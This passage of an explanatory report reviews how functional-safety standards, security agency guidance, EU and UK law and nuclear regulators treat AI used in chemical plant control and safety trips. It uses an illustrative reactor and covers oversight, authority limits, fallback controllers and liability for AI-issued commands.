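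The table applies only to safety functions, so it doesn't cover an AI that chooses setpoints in the basic control system, provided the company claims no more risk reduction for that system than IEC 61511 allows. Sovrano and Masetti's examples from the chemical industry are predicting which alarms will switch on and off repeatedly and diagnosing plant health. An AI could do both without being part of a safety function.

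For the example reactor, whose figures are all illustrative, the row matters only if the company puts an AI inside the safety trip. The present trip is at level 1, where the table has no recommendation. The better trip that could make up for losing the operator's alarm response would be at level 2, where the standard advises against AI.

In practice, the rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle than this row. Engineers following it are expected to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to a part of the program and test that part. A trained network has no separate part for each requirement. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), therefore says that under current IEC 61508 practice, AI does not directly implement safety functions. It calls for other kinds of safety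 argument to fill the gap.

Testing alone is unlikely to fill that gap. By the same calculation as for operator drills, a company needs 299 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the trip fails at most 1 time in 100, and 2,995 to show that it fails at most 1 time in 1,000. A simulator could run that many tests, but the result would be meaningful only if the simulator were realistic. Field experience accumulates slowly. For hardware failure rates, Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A hundred identical controllers would need 34 years to reach that total, and a software upgrade could make the earlier data invalid.

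The claim that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI is close to the truth for a trip at safety integrity level 2 or above, but it overstates what the text says and is wrong about ordinary control.

### Separation in IEC 61511

IEC 61511 has no such table. It refers companies to Part 3 of IEC 61508 if they write safety software in a general-purpose programming language, as they would for a neural network.

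The standard's rule on separation has more effect on an AI controller. If a company does not build its basic control system to the standard's safety requirements, that system must be separate from the trip and independent enough not to compromise it. The two may exchange information, so the reactor's AI could read the trip's thermometer, as long as the connection cannot carry back anything that changes how the trip works.

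The standard also requires independent reviews, called functional safety assessments. Lundteigen describes one that is mandatory before start-up and others that companies repeat during operation, for example every five years. A sample checklist in the text includes checking whether designers separated safety functions from other functions in both hardware and software. A company that gives an AI control between reviews should not wait for the next scheduled one, because the AI may change how often the plant needs the trip.

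IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), released in February, bundles all the parts of IEC 61511. Its date does not show that any part is a new edition.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition is close to being replaced. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) is the third edition of Part 1. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and a standards catalogue still listed it as in development after that date. In June, IEC had registered the final text of Part 3, which covers software, for approval. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

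The new edition addresses AI through "software technology classes", which come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in January 2024:

- in class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards
- in class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would be
- in class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods

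BSI, the British standards body, has published a draft of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* for comment. According to the scope in Part 1, the standard would apply to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft extends safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. A supplier could then claim a level for the computer running a class III network without having shown anything about the network's decisions, so a buyer should ask whether a certificate covers the computer or the network's decisions.

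A small network with two inputs might fall into class I or II because engineers can check its output across the whole range. A large language model would probably fall into class III. The final text may differ from the draft.

Sovrano and Masetti expected Europe to harmonise or replace IEC 61508 by 2024. As of November 2026, the second edition is still the published one, so a company planning a project now should ask its certifier which edition it will apply.

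### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report also classifies AI by how it relates to a safety function. The table lists the report's usage levels with examples from the reactor.

| Level | Place of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make its decisions | A neural network decides when the trip stops the feed |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | An AI checks the trip's thermometer for drift |
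| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, with automatic decisions | An AI generates the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, without automatic decisions | An AI suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI chooses the feed and jacket setpoints |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An AI drafts the monthly steam report |

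The reactor's setpoint AI belongs in level C because its mistakes can cause demands on the trip. Limiting its authority does not move it to level D, because even with a 5% limit on extra feed, the AI could bring the reactor to the trip in 200 minutes. An advisory AI is also in level C if an operator might enter its bad advice.

A company can combine the two scales. At level A1, a class II network needs additional methods to justify its decisions, while a class III network has no accepted methods for doing so. Combining them is much more useful than a general rule on whether AI is allowed, because it distinguishes a neural network that stops the feed from one that only monitors for sensor drift.

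The report suggests surrounding AI inside a safety function with other components. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig adapt this design to a safety trip in *AI and Functional safety* (2024). Limiting logic restricts the AI's output, a supervisory component compares the output with a safe range, and a switch passes control to a simpler backup. They expect companies to put AI in a trip only in rare cases. Those cases would need extra stages of work that existing safety standards do not cover, such as preparing training data and deciding when to retrain.

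Flehmig's version of the design uses a human supervisor to increase trust. A person could reasonably decide whether to install a retrained network. But if the reactor is warming by 2.5 °C a minute, it reaches a hazardous temperature 8 minutes after passing the trip setting, so switching to the backup has to be automatic.

The technical report contains advice but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical Indian edition of it. TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice into preliminary requirements, and in 2024 IET said it was planned for publication in 2026. Before accepting a supplier's claim to follow TS 22440, a company should check whether it has been published and in what form.

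### Predictions and commands

Ladkin's objection to the technical report is about the kind of AI it describes. In the report, a model contains knowledge about a subject and an algorithm uses that knowledge, for instance to make a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that answers questions.

A closed-loop controller does not fit this description. It sends commands to the plant, and it does not query a model, since engineers decide in advance what information it receives. The effect of a command reaches it only through the plant and the sensors. The report treats the algorithm as ordinary software, comparable to a program library, which engineers can check by existing methods. In a neural controller, the network issues the commands, so the part that most needs checking is also the one those methods suit least.

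If an AI predicts that the reactor will be at 84 °C in five minutes, engineers can check the prediction against the thermometer. If it instead commands a jacket setpoint of 55 °C, there may be no single right answer to compare it with, because 54 °C might be equally safe. Whether the command was good depends on the plant's later states and on the commands that follow. Ladkin's requirement that an adaptive controller be accurate on all inputs in its operating envelope is therefore incomplete until engineers define accuracy by the plant states that the commands lead to.

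Ladkin's objection applies mainly to the report's advice on verification. The report gives prediction only as an example of an output, and Ladkin did not examine other examples. The usage levels also work for a controller, as level C shows. But a company that follows the verification advice and checks only the AI's predictions could miss a controller that issues bad commands even though its predictions are accurate.

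IET's guidance comes closer to what a controller needs. It recommends a mechanism to keep the AI's output within a safe boundary, which it expects will often be a protective layer of fixed rules. It also tells companies to consider whether the AI will place more demands on the conventional safety system. IET doubts that anyone could yet trust AI enough to replace that system with it, and warns that following its guidance alone may not satisfy the law.

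### The security agencies' guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its co-authors include the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

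1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, compared with established technology, and what it means for data, suppliers and existing systems.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and checks on compliance.
4. Embed oversight and fail-safe practices, including monitoring and plans for when the AI fails.

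CISA and its partners advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI is changing control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, separate sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person steps in. This advice allows a supervised closed loop, since a person who intervenes at a threshold does not have to approve every command.

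The agencies cite safety concerns and latency (delays in computing or communication) as reasons to keep a person involved. The time a person takes to respond can also be a reason to leave them out, as with the reactor's faster faults. The guidance includes no method for comparing the time a person needs with the time available, so the company has to make that comparison itself.

It advises companies to prepare for AI failures by setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and by adding the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans. Companies should also negotiate with suppliers for the right to disable AI features, and ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection.

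The agencies' strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because such models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies cite no plant experiment, and they made the statement before Alhazmi's successful tests on a simulated plant. But those tests did not include false sensor readings, so they give a company little reason to disregard the advice.

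The agencies prefer arrangements that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access back in, which conflicts with many closed-loop designs. Such arrangements work for an advisory AI in a vendor's cloud, because an operator reads the advice and enters any changes. An AI that writes setpoints every five minutes, however, needs access to the plant network. The company can run it on a computer inside that network, or build a channel that accepts only two numbers, the feed and jacket setpoints, and checks both against the authority limit.

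### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
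- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

An industrial controller running in a supervised closed loop could comply with Article 14 without a person approving each command, if the operator has the information and the time to intervene. The company that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The "stop" button has to start the fallback controller, because a reactor without any temperature control is not in a safe state.

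These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

The list of uses includes critical infrastructure. According to the extract in Myklebust and colleagues' slides, this category covers AI used as a safety component in running important digital networks, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The category does not include chemical plants, refineries, steelworks or medicine factories, however dangerous they are. An AI that protects a boiler in a district heating plant could therefore be high-risk under this heading, but the same AI on the example reactor would not be.

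Even at a listed plant, the category covers only safety components. The Act's definition includes any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A closed-loop controller could meet the second condition. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that reading, an AI that only runs the pumps efficiently is outside the category. A waterworks that plans to use such a controller should get legal advice on this before December 2027.

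A chemical plant may come under the Act by the other route. EU law on pressure equipment covers devices that protect a vessel from exceeding its limits, including some that shut down the process. If an AI were part of such a device, and the law required an outside body to assess the device, the AI could be high-risk from August 2028. This could apply to an AI in the reactor's trip, but not normally to one that only chooses setpoints.

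### Machinery, workplace and nuclear rules

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Machinery with such behaviour must stay within its defined task, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Engineers and lawyers may disagree about whether a network still counts as self-evolving once its training has ended. The reactor's motor-driven stirrer could count as machinery, but the regulation is aimed at machine manufacturers, not at the chemistry inside the vessel.

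Older safety laws already apply to the plant. EU law on major accidents, and the British regulations based on it, require the company running a site with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent such accidents. In the United States, the process safety rules for highly hazardous chemicals require a company to review a change in technology or procedures before making it. Moving an AI from advisory mode to closed loop would normally be such a change, even if the software stayed the same, because the plant operator's task changes.

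Britain has no law specifically on AI in plants. IET explains that the government chose to have existing regulators apply general principles in their own sectors. The Health and Safety Executive applies the same duties to AI as to any other technology. It expects a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety, and controls that reduce the risk, including the risk from cyber attack, as far as is reasonably practicable. These duties set no maximum level of automation, but the company must justify the level it chooses. It would struggle to defend a closed loop if advisory mode brought nearly the same benefit at lower risk.

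Nuclear regulators have written more about autonomy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI plan defines four levels, from AI that gives a person insight to AI that decides with no human intervention, and the agency expects to scrutinize the higher levels more closely. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint considerations in which the scrutiny an AI needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Neither document approves a particular use. A chemical company could also take both autonomy and consequences into account, since an autonomous AI that can only waste steam needs less evidence than an advisory AI whose mistake could burst a vessel.

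### Three arrangements at the reactor

The table applies the main rules to the example reactor. In the bounded closed loop, the AI sends setpoints within an authority limit and the conventional trip stays separate. The entries on EU law are an interpretation, not legal advice.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Advisory | Bounded closed loop | AI inside the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current, third edition in final approval | Outside the AI row | Outside the AI row | No recommendation at level 1, advised against from level 2 |
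| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | Usage level C | Usage level C | Usage level A1 |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Supported | Limit it without a human in the loop | Language models advised against |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but not yet applicable | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered from August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Outside assessment if it is a learning safety component of machinery |
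| Workplace and major-accident law | Binding | Assess and control the risk | Assess and control the risk | Assess and control the risk |

The rules are most consistent about the trip. No document in the table prohibits all AI in the trip function, but the standards make it hard to justify and the agencies advise against the most flexible kind. A conventional trip avoids these problems.

The security agencies and ONR conflict over fast decisions, because the agencies want a human in the loop for safety, while ONR expects automatic protection where a nuclear fault leaves less than about 30 minutes to respond. A fixed rule that halves the feed when the reactor passes 90 °C satisfies both, because it acts in time and the AI takes no active control. The conflict remains where a decision must be made too quickly for a person and is too complicated for a fixed rule. In that case, the company would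 have to explain in its risk assessment why it departed from the agencies' advice.

The plant's owner decides much of the rest. None of these rules specifies how wide the authority limit should be, how long a trial should last, how many units one operator may supervise, or which setpoints an AI may change. An inspector can still ask for the reasons behind each choice, so the owner should keep the calculations and test results that led to it.

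### Who answers for a command

The company that runs the plant is primarily responsible for a command the AI issues, because it decided to connect the AI and controls the conditions in which the AI works. The AI itself has no legal duties and cannot pay damages. CISA and its partners state the general principle: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." A contract with the vendor can settle who pays for a loss, but it does not release the company from its duties to workers, neighbours and the regulator.

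The vendor may be responsible as well. IET asks who is responsible for behaviour that a system learns after delivery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly answers this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it was defective. An injured worker or neighbour could claim against the manufacturer. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so the company would have to rely on its contract or other law to recover the cost of a ruined reactor.

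Individual operators also have duties under British law, which requires employees to take reasonable care for their own safety and that of others. IET asks whether an operator who oversees an AI is negligent if it causes harm without the operator's intent or permission, but does not answer. The answer would probably depend on what the operator could have known and done. For example, an operator who had twenty seconds to judge a setpoint from a false reading would probably be judged differently from one who ignored a clear warning for half an hour.

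Suppose the reactor trips after the AI raises the feed by 5%. If the company set the limit at 5% without checking the cooling, the company is mainly at fault. If the vendor installed an update overnight without permission, the vendor may share the blame. If an engineer widened the limit from 5% to 50% against the vendor's instructions, the company will struggle to blame the product.

The company can tell these cases apart only if it has kept the right records. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise a command the AI sent through an operator's account will look like the operator's own. The log should also show the software version, the authority limit in force, and any change to either, including who approved it.
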